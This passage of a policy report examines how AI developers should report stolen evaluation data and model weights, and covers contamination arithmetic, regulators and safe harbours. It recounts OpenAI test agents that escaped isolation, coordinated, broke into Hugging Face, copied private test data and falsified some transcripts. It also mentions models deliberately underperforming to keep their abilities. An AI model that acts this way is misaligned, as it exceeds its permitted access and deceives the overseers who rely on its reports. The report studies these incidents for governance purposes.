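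| Government tests, some of them classified | Any of the above, and a foreign state learns what officials worry about | Cleared experts write a new test |

A hazardous test set can do harm even if nobody uses it with an AI model. Its questions and answers might together explain how to get past the problems that usually stop an amateur from making a pathogen. Someone could also use the set to train a model in the subject.

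Transcripts record what a model did in a test and sometimes its reasoning. A file of failed safety tests would show an attacker which requests get past the model's defences. Developers also guard transcripts for commercial reasons. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, investigated the July 2026 breach of Hugging Face. OpenAI let it publish only thirty raw excerpts of the models' reasoning, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

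The questions in a government test can reveal information even without the answers. A question about one step in building a nuclear weapon suggests that officials think this step matters. American law treats information about nuclear weapon design as classified from the moment someone creates it, so a company could in principle write a classified test question without having seen a government secret.

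### How a leaked answer changes a safety result

Contamination means that a test's questions or answers have entered a model's training data. It usually happens like this:

1. Someone puts the questions and answers where others can read them, such as a public dataset or a forum.
2. A developer's software collects that page, along with billions of others, as training material.
3. The developer's filters miss it, perhaps because someone has reworded or translated the text.
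4. The model learns the answers in training, most reliably if they appear many times.
5. The developer runs the test, and the model repeats answers that it could not have worked out.
6. The company takes the score as a measure of the model and makes a decision based on it.

An agent with internet access can skip most of these steps by looking up the answers during the test.

Suppose a fraction *c* of the questions has leaked. The model gets a share *m* of the leaked questions right and a share *p* of the others. Its score is then

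(1 − *c*)*p* + *cm*

Suppose a company will release a model only if it refuses at least 95 per cent of the dangerous requests in a test. The model refuses 88 per cent of dangerous requests it has not seen before, but 60 per cent of the test requests have leaked, and it has learned to refuse all of those. It scores 0.4 × 88 + 0.6 × 100, or 95.2 per cent, and passes. Once released, it will still answer about one new dangerous request in eight.

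In a test of dangerous knowledge, the same leak has the opposite effect, making a model look more dangerous than it is. If a model would score 20 per cent without the leak, but has seen 30 per cent of the questions and gets 95 per cent of those right, it scores 42.5 per cent. The company may then add costly safeguards that the model doesn't need. Overestimating the danger is safer than underestimating it, but a company that knows about one leak will be tempted to blame it for every alarming score.

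A leak could also lower a model's score. In 2024 Apollo Research, a British evaluation company, found that some models deliberately got arithmetic questions wrong after reading that high scores would lead their developers to remove abilities. A document explaining a test's purpose might have a similar effect if it ends up in the training data.

Transcripts can change the behaviour that a test is meant to measure. In 2025 Anthropic reported that an early version of Claude Opus 4 sometimes repeated fictional details from the company's experiments on deceptive AI. It traced this to transcripts it had published, which had then ended up in the model's training data.

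### Checking for contamination

The easiest way to check for leakage is with a marker string, a long random sequence that appears nowhere else. The test's owner puts it in every file, and developers discard any training document that contains it. They can also give the trained model the first half of the string and ask it to complete the rest. If it can, it was probably trained on a marked file.

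Marker strings mainly catch careless copying, because a thief can delete them. BIG-bench, a large public collection of tests, has carried one from the start, yet OpenAI found in 2023 that parts of the collection had entered GPT-4's training data, and it left BIG-bench out of the model's published results. Developers also search for long runs of identical words, but this misses paraphrases and translations.

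Testing a model on new questions of the same kind and difficulty gives better evidence, because a model that has memorised the old questions should do worse on the new ones. In 2024 Scale AI, which supplies data to AI developers, wrote about 1,200 new questions to match a popular test of school arithmetic. Some models scored up to 8 percentage points lower on the new questions, while the leading models at the time scored almost the same on both tests.

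Microsoft researchers found a larger gap in 2025 on SWE-bench Verified, which tests how well models repair software. They showed models a description of each fault, without the code, and asked which file contained the fault. The best model named the right file for 76 per cent of the problems in the test, compared with at most 53 per cent for problems from software outside it. Memorisation is a likely explanation, but the test draws on famous programs, which a model would know better than obscure ones even if it had never seen the test.

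Such comparisons need many questions. Suppose a model answers 80 per cent of 200 old questions correctly and 68 per cent of 200 new ones. The standard error of the 12-point gap is

√(0.80 × 0.20/200 + 0.68 × 0.32/200) ≈ 4.3 points

so chance alone is an unlikely explanation. With only 50 questions in each set, the standard error is 8.7 points and the same gap could easily be luck. A test about biological weapons may well be that small, since few people are qualified to write one. Its owner could know that someone had stolen the answers and still be unable to show that any model had learned them, so a reporting rule shouldn't wait for proof of contamination.

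### What OpenAI's agents took from Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. The company had switched off some of its usual safeguards to see what the models could do, but it meant to keep the agents isolated from the internet and from each other. Some agents attacked Hugging Face without any human telling them to. METR found that about 1,200 agents had found a way to exchange messages and that about 700 joined the attack.

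| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 11–13 July | The agents break into parts of Hugging Face's systems and copy private data |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the breach without knowing who was behind it |
| 19 July | An alert about OpenAI's own systems starts an investigation there |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the breach and tells Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public |
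| 23 July | The European Commission confirms that OpenAI has notified it |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish their reports |

OpenAI therefore identified its own agents nine days after the break-in began and four days after the victim went public. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) acknowledges that one of the company's teams had already seen agents leaving messages and reaching the internet in late May. The leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know how significant those observations were.

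According to OpenAI's technical report, the agents took two private files from CyberGym, a related hacking test, and ten protected rows from a dataset for evaluating models. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol also copied some private evaluation data into a public dataset, which is the first step towards contamination. Other agents publicly posted one of the CyberGym files but had encrypted it, so software that gathers training data could not have read it.

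METR concluded in August that the models seemed to have attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked, and much less to steal answer keys. They could already work out the expected answers, but they had read the published ExploitGym paper and inferred that the scorer would reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how answers were obtained, so the attack could not have improved their scores. OpenAI (2026) had initially written, on 21 July, that the models broke in to obtain test solutions. Hugging Face has also softened what it first wrote about answer keys, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*.

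METR's account of the motive is the best available, but it has limits. Three researchers spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, though they say the agents were often unreliable. OpenAI could also remove any non-public information from their report, but METR says the report discloses any removals that were important to its conclusions.

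A rule that covers only the copying of evaluation data would miss two problems. ExploitGym was unreliable before anyone entered Hugging Face, because agents could produce correct answers without doing the task. In about 7 per cent of the transcripts that METR evaluated, agents falsified part of the record of what they did, always on a small scale. An altered transcript can lead a developer to make a bad safety decision even if nobody steals or leaks it.

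### How officials read the breach

At a hearing in California's legislature on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of the Governor's Office of Emergency Services said that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. His office later told Mission Local, a San Francisco news site, that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

Arnold and Llerena (2026) explain in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that three of the law's four headings require harm that did not occur, which leaves only the one about a model that deceives its developer. The agents' conduct may have been deceptive, and the exception for tests designed to provoke deception arguably does not apply because ExploitGym was not designed for that. But the deception must also demonstrate a materially higher catastrophic risk, which they considered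 the hardest element to satisfy because the breach injured nobody and cost little.

They wrote in July, and Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its evidence that agents had falsified transcripts. That evidence strengthens the case for deception but doesn't settle the question of catastrophic risk. Arnold and Llerena object that a company may need an investigation to find out whether a model deceived it, and that a report is meant to prompt that investigation.

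None of this depended on the copied test files. SB 53 mentions only weights, so a human spy who took the same files would not have triggered it either.

European Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier confirmed on 23 July that OpenAI had sent a notification, according to EFE's *Bruselas dice que tiene «buena colaboración» con OpenAI tras su incidente cibernético*. OpenAI sent it within three days of linking its agents to the breach, which met the five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches in the EU's code of practice.

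The notification doesn't prove that the law required it. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Bastians and Herbosch, 2026) argues that this breach was reportable but that future ones may not be. *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* (Küsters) points out that the AI Act exempts testing before a model goes on the market. *Hugging-Face-Hack* (Hardwareluxx) reports that a Commission official thinks the act can apply if a model escapes from its test and affects the European market. OpenAI sells GPT-5.6 Sol, so the exemption is probably a weaker defence for what that model's agents did, including copying evaluation data into a public dataset.

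The Commission later decided that the information OpenAI and Anthropic had volunteered about their incidents was insufficient, and asked both for more. OpenAI filed an incident report after its agents took over a dormant German wiki, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*. But it filed no formal report on the RubyGems incident, according to Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*. The Euractiv article adds that the act isn't entirely clear about how serious an incident must be to require a report.

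### Which rules might cover stolen test data

No AI law in force appears to name evaluation data as something whose theft a company must report, and neither do the main bills in Congress. Some general clauses could cover part of it:

- The EU code's heading for serious cybersecurity breaches includes the theft of weights but isn't limited to it. A large theft of safety transcripts might qualify.
- Private test results would probably fit the clause on foreign adversaries in S. 4656, the bill on Pentagon contractors, but only if the thief worked for such an adversary.
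- CIRCIA, the US reporting law for critical infrastructure, would cover a substantial loss of confidentiality if the final rule keeps that test. A collection of hazardous material has a better claim to be substantial than an arithmetic test.
- The rules for companies cleared for classified work already require them to report the loss or suspected compromise of classified information promptly. A classified test is therefore the best protected of the four kinds.

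The AI Incident Reporting Act's clause on "internal artifacts" probably doesn't cover evaluation data, since nobody can reproduce a model from the tests used to evaluate it. The answers to held-out test questions are the least protected, although losing them can undermine a release decision without anyone noticing.

### When someone else holds the data

Several parties may hold parts of the same test. In the July breach, the agents entered both Hugging Face, which stored private CyberGym files for its users, and a copy of the test run by a customer of Modal, another cloud company. Dubach notes that the copy had an access point that the original test lacks. If a human criminal had done this, no frontier developer would have been involved, so the American state laws would not have applied to anyone. Hugging Face told law enforcement anyway, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach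 of Hugging Face systems, companies say*, and promised to contact any affected parties directly.

Lemieux and Abouzeid divide responsibility for preventing such incidents among developers, evaluation partners, operators and platforms, since each controls part of the setting. Reporting could follow the same division. Whoever held the stolen data would tell its owner at once, and every developer that relies on the test would then decide whether it had to tell a regulator. Similarly, under European privacy law, a contractor that loses personal data must tell the company it works for, and that company reports to the authority.

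This arrangement is weak because the regulator depends on the developer to pass the news on. Suppose an evaluator loses transcripts that show a model explaining how to make a nerve agent. The developer would rather deal with this quietly, and the evaluator needs the developer's goodwill to keep its access. METR says that its work depends on good relationships with companies, and that the risk of discouraging them from inviting outside investigators influenced some of its judgement calls in drafting its August report on the breach, though it stands by its conclusions. A legal duty to report would still help an evaluator in that position, because the evaluator could tell the developer that it had no choice.

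For hazardous test sets and transcripts that reveal serious weaknesses, the holder should tell the owner and the regulator at the same time. For answer keys, telling the owner is enough at first. Developers could write both duties into their contracts with evaluators, and a legislature could require them to. Contracts wouldn't cover an academic who wrote a test and emailed it to colleagues, which is how many tests start out. But a developer can refuse to base a safety decision on a test whose owner won't agree to give notice.

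### A deadline tied to the next decision

A leaked answer key does harm when someone relies on the test's results, so the reporting deadline could depend on when those results will next be used. The key's holder would notify the test's owner immediately, the owner would warn every developer it knows to be using the test, and each developer would tell its regulator before the next decision that relies on a result.

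Suppose an evaluator discovers on Monday 1 March 2027 that someone has copied the answers to its test of biological knowledge. One developer, relying partly on that test, plans to release a model on 5 March, and another plans a release in June. The first must report by 5 March or stop relying on the test, while the second has three months to find a replacement. A fixed limit of 15 days would let the first developer release its model 11 days before the report was due, and a fixed limit of 72 hours would make the second report long before the regulator had anything to decide.

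The arrangement has gaps. A developer that uses a model internally may decide every week to give it more access, and these small decisions are rarely scheduled. The law would have to list which decisions count, such as a public release, the first internal use of a new model or a change to its safeguards. It would also have to cover decisions already made. If the thief copied the answers in October, every result since then is suspect, and a model that passed in December may already be on sale. In that case there is no later decision to set the deadline, so the company should have a fixed period, perhaps 15 days, to report the problem and say how it will retest.

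A company could also avoid reporting by dropping the test and putting nothing in its place. Similarly, Arnold and Llerena warn that if a risk assessment triggers a duty to report, and the law sets no minimum standard for the assessment, companies have a reason to do less of it. A developer that drops a leaked test should therefore have to say what replaced it.

Hazardous content and transcripts of failed safeguards need an ordinary deadline, because an attacker can use them on the day of the theft. A deadline of 72 hours from reasonable belief would match the FRONTIER Act's limit for weights. Arnold and Llerena suggest a simple notice first and a full report once the company has dealt with the incident, which would work for both kinds.

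### Why most benchmarks need no separate duty

A benchmark is a standard test for comparing models. Many benchmarks are public from the start, so nobody can steal them. Developers routinely find traces of them in training data, and an official notified that a model had been trained on school arithmetic questions from a benchmark would have no action to take. This contamination mainly harms customers who believe inflated scores, which other researchers can expose by writing new questions.

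Requiring a report for every leak would also produce many reports. If a developer runs 200 tests, and each has a 10 per cent chance in any month of showing a new sign of a leak, it would file about 240 reports a year. If only six of the tests inform its safety decisions, a rule limited to those six would produce about seven. Universities and small research groups, which write many of these tests without pay, might stop sharing them if every leak meant legal paperwork.

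Whether a test is secret doesn't reliably show how important it is. The ExploitGym paper and code were public, yet OpenAI used the test to help decide which safeguards a model needed. A workable rule would require each developer to list in advance the tests its safety decisions rely on and to report anything that makes one of those results unreliable, whether someone stole the answers or an agent worked them out from public code.

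## Who receives the report, and why a company would file it

Depending on the law or bill, a company would report an AI incident to a state emergency office, a bank regulator, a state attorney general, the US Commerce Department, the Pentagon or the European Commission. These bodies differ greatly in what they can do with an urgent warning and in how well they keep secrets. The choice of recipient also affects whether the company reports at all, because it will talk more freely to an office that can help it than to one that can fine it.

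### What each recipient can do on the first day

The table compares the offices a developer might call if it noticed at 3 a.m. that someone was copying its weights to a rented server abroad. The last column gives a case in which the office, or another part of the same government, failed to protect sensitive information.

| Recipient | Most useful first-day action | Main limit | A past failure |
|---|---|---|---|
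| California's Office of Emergency Services | Alert police and state agencies at any hour | No power over a server abroad | In 2022 the state's justice department accidentally published gun-permit holders' data |
| Commerce Department | Explain what the stolen model can do, through its AI testing centre | Not an emergency service | In 2023 Chinese hackers read the commerce secretary's email |
| CISA | Warn hospitals, power companies and other developers | Can't seize a server | In 2024 hackers entered a system that held chemical plants' security plans |
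| NSA | Search foreign intelligence for the thief | May be unable to share what it finds | In 2016 and 2017 a group published its hacking tools |
| FBI | Seek a warrant, or help from foreign police | The state AI laws don't name it | In 2022 a hacker took the member list of its information-sharing programme |
| EU AI Office | Question the developer and inform national authorities | No police powers | In 2020 hackers copied vaccine files from another EU body, the European Medicines Agency |

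The FBI is the most useful of these while the copying is under way, because it can get a court or a foreign police force to act on the server. The Commerce Department becomes more useful later, when officials want to know what a thief could do with the model. No office can do everything, so the one that receives the report has to pass the warning on within the hour.

An office's power to punish also affects whether companies will report to it. In 1975 the US aviation regulator invited pilots to report their own mistakes, but many were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which can't punish pilots, took over collecting the reports the following year, and it removes names before sharing them. In *Message Incoming*, Croxton, Robusto and colleagues (2024) wanted NIST, the standards agency within the Commerce Department, to play a similar role for AI. They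 preferred it to CISA, which they doubted could handle harms such as discrimination or help counter biological weapons.

That reasoning suits a hub for every kind of AI incident, but for stolen weights, CISA's experience with intruders matters more. NASA's method also works less well with AI developers. Removing a pilot's name hides one person among hundreds of thousands, but if an official warns that "a leading developer" has lost its weights, journalists trying to identify it have only about five companies to check.

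A collection of breach reports is worth stealing. If every developer reports to several offices, each office holds nearly the whole collection, which gives thieves more copies to target. Suppose each office has a 2 per cent chance of having its copy stolen in a year. With eight offices, the chance that at least one copy is stolen is 1 − 0.98⁸, or about 15 per cent. A single central office would attract more attacks, but even if that tripled its risk to 6 per cent, one copy would still be safer than eight. The office can also limit the damage from a theft by collecting only the information it needs to act on and inspecting the rest at the company.

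### Eight filings for one theft

A company could realistically file eight copies of its report. The developer in the earlier example learns at 9 a.m. on Monday 11 January 2027 that someone stole its weights and that the stolen copy has led to an injury. Suppose it is also a listed company and a defence contractor, and that the intruder also took some Pentagon information and European users' personal data.

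| Recipient | Due |
|---|---|
| New York's AI office | Thursday 14 January, 9 a.m. |
| Illinois's emergency agency | Thursday 14 January, 9 a.m. |
| Illinois's attorney general | Thursday 14 January, 9 a.m. |
| The Pentagon | Thursday 14 January, 9 a.m. |
| A European data protection authority | Thursday 14 January, 9 a.m. |
| The SEC, if the company decides on Monday that the theft is material | Friday 15 January |
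| The EU AI Office | Saturday 16 January |
| California's Office of Emergency Services | Tuesday 26 January |

CIRCIA, the federal law on critical infrastructure, would add a ninth filing once its rule takes effect. If each notice takes three hours to write and check, the existing eight take 24 hours of work, 15 of them in the first three days. A shared form on a common website might take five hours in total. The company's lawyers would still have to decide which laws applied, because the laws would still have different reporting triggers.

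The problem is older than AI. In 2023 the Department of Homeland Security counted 45 federal requirements to report cyber incidents, administered by 22 agencies. CIRCIA partly addresses this by exempting a company from reporting to CISA if it has already given another federal agency substantially similar information and the two agencies have agreed to share reports. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a single entry point for reports under five EU laws, including the GDPR and NIS2 but not the AI Act.

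The Information Technology Industry Council, a trade group whose members include Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft, wants a single American standard. SC Media's *Tech industry pushes White House to use AI cyber defenses* reports that the group would require a report 72 hours after a company confirms an incident, and would exempt third-party service providers. A single standard would save work, but this one would have serious drawbacks. In the invented theft of 1 March, it would move the report from early September to 23 September. The exemption might also excuse a hosting company such as Fireworks AI, where an intruder reached customers' unfinished models.

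A better entry point would keep the earliest deadline and let one call satisfy all the deadlines. It would forward to each recipient only the information that recipient could use, such as the server's address to the FBI and the intruder's methods to CISA. The three states could accept such a report in place of the one they require, since each allows for a federal equivalent.

### The process that Washington is building

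On 9 October, the White House's Super Intelligence Force demanded immediate reports. A few days later, at its first formal meeting, it assigned Emil Michael, the Pentagon's under secretary for research and engineering, to design a way to receive them, as Hoefer recounts. Michael is well placed to connect developers with the NSA, which is part of the Pentagon. But the Pentagon also buys AI systems and has been in a public dispute with Anthropic. A company may hesitate to give a customer a list of its security failures, so the people who read the reports should be separate from those who award contracts.

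On 16 October three agencies published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, 2026), a set of ten voluntary practices. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI.) The last three deal with reporting. National Law Review summarises them roughly in this order:

1. Tell everyone whose systems an agent compromised, even if they weren't its final target, and share timelines and transcripts with their response teams.
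2. Meet any legal duty to report, including to CISA and law enforcement. After that, voluntarily share details of the incident or near miss with specialist centres at NIST and the NSA.
3. Inform the public where appropriate. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* quotes the timing as "as early as feasible".

These practices add little for an ordinary theft of weights, because they cover "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody instructed and that break its operator's limits. An agent copying its own weights on its own initiative would be one example. Theft by a spy would be a cybersecurity incident, for which the practices refer companies to their existing legal duties. The same would apply if an agent copied the weights on a spy's hidden instructions, because the agencies treat such actions as instructed.

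The practices may still matter in court. The National Law Review expects them to become a benchmark for reasonable conduct, so a developer that ignored them might have to explain why. It also notes that they don't address legal privilege, which can keep a company's communications with its lawyers out of a lawsuit. A company asked to share a full timeline would want to know whether doing so gives up that protection. MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* says that NIST plans to do more work on AI-specific reporting and to update its main incident-response guide.

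On 12 November the task force turned from threats to relief, but accounts of the relief differ. Shorouk News, relaying a Bloomberg report based on one unnamed official, says the task force urged agencies to limit liability for security incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones. Geller's *White House task force says companies deserve liability relief for AI-fueled cyberattacks* describes relief from enforcement for companies when an AI-driven attack overwhelms their defences. CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* mentions options for protecting critical infrastructure providers that come forward.

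The difference matters to a developer whose weights were taken by an employee, because only the Bloomberg version would clearly help it. If relief depends on the kind of attack, as in Geller's version, and not on whether the company reported it, the company has no new reason to report. The task force also only made a recommendation, which can't stop customers from suing or states from enforcing their own laws.

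Twelve months is also short compared with how long spies can stay hidden. In the BRICKSTORM campaign, they stayed hidden for 393 days on average. If a spy stole a model on 12 November 2026 and stayed hidden that long, the developer would find out on 10 December 2027, four weeks after the relief ended. An agency that wants to hear about such thefts should protect any prompt report of a theft that occurred during the relief period, even if the company discovers the theft after the period ends.

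A company's lawyer who remembers what officials said in October won't rely on the very different, informal promise they made in November. In October Scott Kupor, a vice chair of the task force, said that it would work with the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the SEC to enforce existing laws, according to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the ‘Super Intelligence’ task force will push AI*. He also wanted the government to check companies' safety claims itself. MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* quotes him as saying that officials won't "sit around and wait for the companies to tell us they've done their work".

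MeriTalk reported that Jay Clayton, the task force's head, has called incident reporting a central priority. The task force's recommendations, due in early February 2027, could settle who receives reports and what protection a company gets for filing one, though they wouldn't bind companies by themselves.

### Two breaches that companies kept quiet

In early 2023 a hacker got into an internal forum where OpenAI's employees discussed their latest work, and copied details about the design of the company's technology. The New York Times, which revealed the breach in July 2024, reported that the hacker had not reached the systems where OpenAI builds and keeps its models. Executives told the staff in April 2023 and also told the board. They did not tell the public or the FBI, reportedly because the hacker had taken no customer or partner data and they believed he was a private individual with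 no ties to a foreign government.

OpenAI apparently broke no reporting law. But its executives had to guess who the hacker was, while the FBI or the NSA could have compared the evidence with other cases. This is a strong argument for reporting even breaches that look harmless, because a company often can't tell whether they are harmless. The state AI laws wouldn't require OpenAI to report the same breach today, since forum posts aren't model weights.

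Uber went much further by concealing a breach. In November 2016 two hackers told the company that they had copied data on 57 million passengers and drivers. The FTC was already investigating Uber over an earlier breach, and Joe Sullivan, the company's security chief, had testified to the commission ten days before. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 through a programme meant for researchers who find security flaws, and had them sign agreements falsely stating that they had taken no data. A new chief executive disclosed the breach a year later, and in 2018 Uber agreed to pay $148 million to settle with the states.

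In October 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC and of misprision of a felony (actively concealing someone else's serious crime). The judge sentenced him to three years' probation and a $50,000 fine, and an appeals court upheld the convictions in 2025. The concealment may also have harmed Lynda.com, a training website. The same hackers broke into it in December 2016 and tried to extort money from its owner.

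The two cases show what American law already punishes. A company that only keeps quiet about a theft may commit no offence, but it takes a much greater risk if it lies to investigators, falsifies documents or pays a thief to do either. A reporting law makes silence an offence, which matters most for companies that no agency is investigating.

Insiders played a large part in exposing the Uber and OpenAI breaches. Uber's new management ordered an inquiry, and people familiar with the OpenAI breach spoke to a reporter. Neither company could count on everyone who knew about its breach to stay quiet for years.

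### What filing costs, and what silence costs

A candid report shows what failed, when the company found out and what its engineers knew. Hoefer points out that this is as useful to a plaintiff or a prosecutor as to someone trying to prevent the next incident. Timothy Laseter, a business professor at the University of Virginia, fears that companies will hide problems if a report automatically brings punishment or a shutdown (Buie-Moltz, *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Shows Why Rapid Disclosure Matters for AI Governance*, 2026). That fear has some basis, because on 18 November California's governor published recommendations that would both expand incident reporting and let the state order an emergency shutdown of a model (Random Lengths News, *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards*, 2026).

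In this example, which uses invented figures, a developer discovers that a spy copied its weights and left. If the developer reports the theft, it expects to lose $30 million through lawsuits, cancelled contracts and official scrutiny. If it stays silent, there is a 20 per cent chance that the theft becomes known anyway. It would then lose the same $30 million, another $40 million because customers and courts resent the concealment, and a $1 million fine, California's maximum for one violation.

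- Cost of filing: 30
- Expected cost of silence: 0.20 × (30 + 40 + 1) = 14.2

A company that cared only about money would stay silent. The next table changes some of the assumptions.

| Change | Cost of filing | Expected cost of silence | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 14.2 | Silence |
| The chance of exposure rises to 50 per cent | 30 | 35.5 | Filing |
| The fine rises to 100 | 30 | 34 | Filing |
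| Safe harbour cuts the cost of filing to 12 | 12 | 14.2 | Filing |
| Safe harbour cuts it to 20, and the chance of exposure rises to 30 per cent | 20 | 21.3 | Filing |

The FRONTIER Act's daily penalties could total $100 million. The option in the last row may be easier to achieve, since it combines two modest changes.

The chance of exposure varies with the kind of incident. When OpenAI's agents entered other organisations' systems, those organisations and outside researchers could notice. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* says that the company acknowledged some incidents only after third parties reported them. A theft of weights can go unnoticed outside the developer. It may still come out through an employee, the thief's trial or an intelligence agency, so inspections and whistleblower protections make it riskier for the company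 to stay silent.

The comparison also shows that greater liability makes hiding a theft more attractive unless the report has some protection, although it may well improve security. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) describes Representative Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act, which would make it easier for third parties to sue AI developers. If a law of this kind added $10 million to the cost of any theft that becomes known, filing would cost $40 million and silence would cost $16.2 million, because the silent company pays the extra amount only if someone exposes the theft.

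Companies don't always make the cheapest choice. Some managers would report because they think it's right, or because they want the FBI's help. The person who decides may also care more about avoiding a criminal conviction than about the company's losses, and Sullivan's case probably frightens security chiefs more than a corporate fine would.

### GovAI's seven recommendations

GovAI, an AI policy research organisation, published *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* on 18 September 2026. It responds mainly to AI agents that attacked outside systems, but most of its recommendations also apply to theft.

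| Recommendation | What it could mean for a theft of weights |
|---|---|
| Require reports of near misses | The authority learns of a weakness before a thief uses it |
| Cover training, evaluation and internal use | Unreleased models are included |
| Require independent investigations of serious cases | The company doesn't decide alone what an intruder took |
| Require more reliable attribution of agents' actions | Investigators can tell whether a model or a person made the copy |
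| Specify which data developers must preserve | Records of the theft survive |
| Pilot safe harbour arrangements | A candid early report becomes less risky |
| Require plans to fix failures, check on them and share lessons | Other developers can close the same gap |

The NIST, NSA and CISA practices suggest that preserving evidence of a breach would include keeping saved versions of the model, network logs and records of the actions that controls blocked. These records help investigators, but they also help anyone who sues the company, so its lawyers will prefer short retention periods unless the law requires longer ones. Some protection for companies that report breaches makes a longer retention requirement easier for them to accept.

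An authority could test whether safe harbour works by tracking reports of near misses. Thefts of frontier weights are probably so rare that a two-year pilot might not include one, but near misses should be common enough to show whether companies report more of them than before, and report them sooner. The authority could require companies to report thefts and let them report near misses to an office with no power to punish them. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which examines nine reporting systems in safety-critical industries, discusses both kinds of channel.

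The ROOT CAUSE Act, a proposal in Congress that resembles GovAI's third recommendation, would create a board within CISA to investigate major cyber incidents, including attacks linked to AI. ExecutiveGov reports that the board would have no power to regulate, and that nobody would face civil or criminal liability based on its findings. The board would choose cases by majority vote, so the bill doesn't guarantee that it would investigate a given theft.

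### Does safe harbour excuse poor security?

Safe harbour limits the legal consequences for companies that report properly. Critics can fairly object that a company that saved money on security shouldn't escape the consequences by reporting the breach. Whether a company can escape them this way depends on what the law protects.

CIRCIA mainly protects the report itself. Regulators generally can't base an enforcement action on information they obtained solely through the report, and plaintiffs can't use the report as evidence. Both can still use logs and emails that the company would have had anyway, so a negligent company can still lose a lawsuit.

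Full immunity would protect the company's conduct as well, and could weaken security. Suppose a safeguard costs $10 million a year and lowers the yearly chance of a theft from 10 to 5 per cent. A theft would cost the developer $100 million in lost business and $150 million in liability. The safeguard saves an average of 0.05 × $250 million, or $12.5 million a year, so it is worth buying. If a report removed all liability, the saving would fall to $5 million, and a company that thought only of money would not buy the safeguard. If a report removed a fifth of the liability, the saving would be $11 million, and the company would still buy it.

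The task force's idea is closer to immunity, at least in Geller's account, because it asks agencies not to act against the attacked companies at all. The administration argues that AI has made attacks so much stronger that recently reasonable defences are no longer enough. That may be a good reason not to punish a company with careful defences, but it doesn't excuse one that left a key to its weights on a public web page.

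Aviation shows how to limit the protection given to those who report. A pilot who reports a violation to NASA within ten days can avoid a fine or suspension, but only if the violation was inadvertent and involved no accident or crime. The regulator may still record the violation, and it gives no protection to a pilot it has found in violation of a rule during the previous five years.

An equivalent rule for developers would reduce the penalty if the company reported promptly and honestly, preserved the evidence and fixed the weakness. The reduction wouldn't cover lies, deliberate neglect or a flaw that the company had already promised to fix. The pilots' rule excludes accidents, but a rule for developers couldn't exclude every case in which someone suffered harm, because the authority wants companies to report thefts of weights.

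*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* proposes safe harbours where reporting is part of a regulatory regime. For voluntary schemes, it proposes that developers pay a sum in advance, as an incentive, and get it back in stages if they take part in good faith. Good faith is hard to judge when a company reports nothing, because it may have had no incidents or may be hiding one. The authority could link repayment to things it can check, such as whether the company carried out its scheduled searches.

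### Secrecy, publication and warnings

Confidentiality protects the company's reputation and keeps a thief from learning that investigators have noticed the theft. But it shouldn't delay warnings to people who can still protect themselves. A company that has lost its customers' passwords needs to tell those customers at once, even if its report to the government is confidential.

Other developers need to know how the intruder behaved but usually don't need the victim's name. An authority could send them a description within hours and hold back details that would reveal an investigation. Agencies already use the Traffic Light Protocol, a set of labels for how widely recipients may share a document. The October practices are labeled "clear", which allows unlimited sharing. A warning about a live intrusion might be labeled "red", which restricts it to the people who receive it directly.

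If the thief used an unknown flaw in common software, the warning also has to reach the software's maker. In 2026, the federal government set up a clearinghouse called Gold Eagle for flaws that AI discovers. Mondaq's *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* says that the Treasury, CISA and the Pentagon run it together, and that companies deciding whether to join still have questions about liability and confidentiality.

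Developers can also warn each other directly. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Serious Incident Reporting Government Notifications* (2025) describes an agreement whose signatories include Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It covers unauthorised access to frontier models, but the institute found the details of its use unclear. Competitors may worry that exchanging information breaks antitrust law. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces that risk when they share technical details of an attack, but CNA reported in November that the act was due to expire in December 2026. If Congress lets it lapse, companies' lawyers will probably want to review each warning first, which could delay it by hours while the intruder is still active elsewhere.

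The public can wait longer than customers and other developers to learn of a breach, but not indefinitely. Permanent secrecy would also hide the authority's own mistakes, such as a warning it forgot to pass on. California will publish annual summaries that combine reports and omit names, but there are so few developers that readers may guess which company a summary describes. A law could instead require a public account once other developers have fixed the weakness or after 90 days, whichever comes first, unless a senior official gives written reasons for a further delay.
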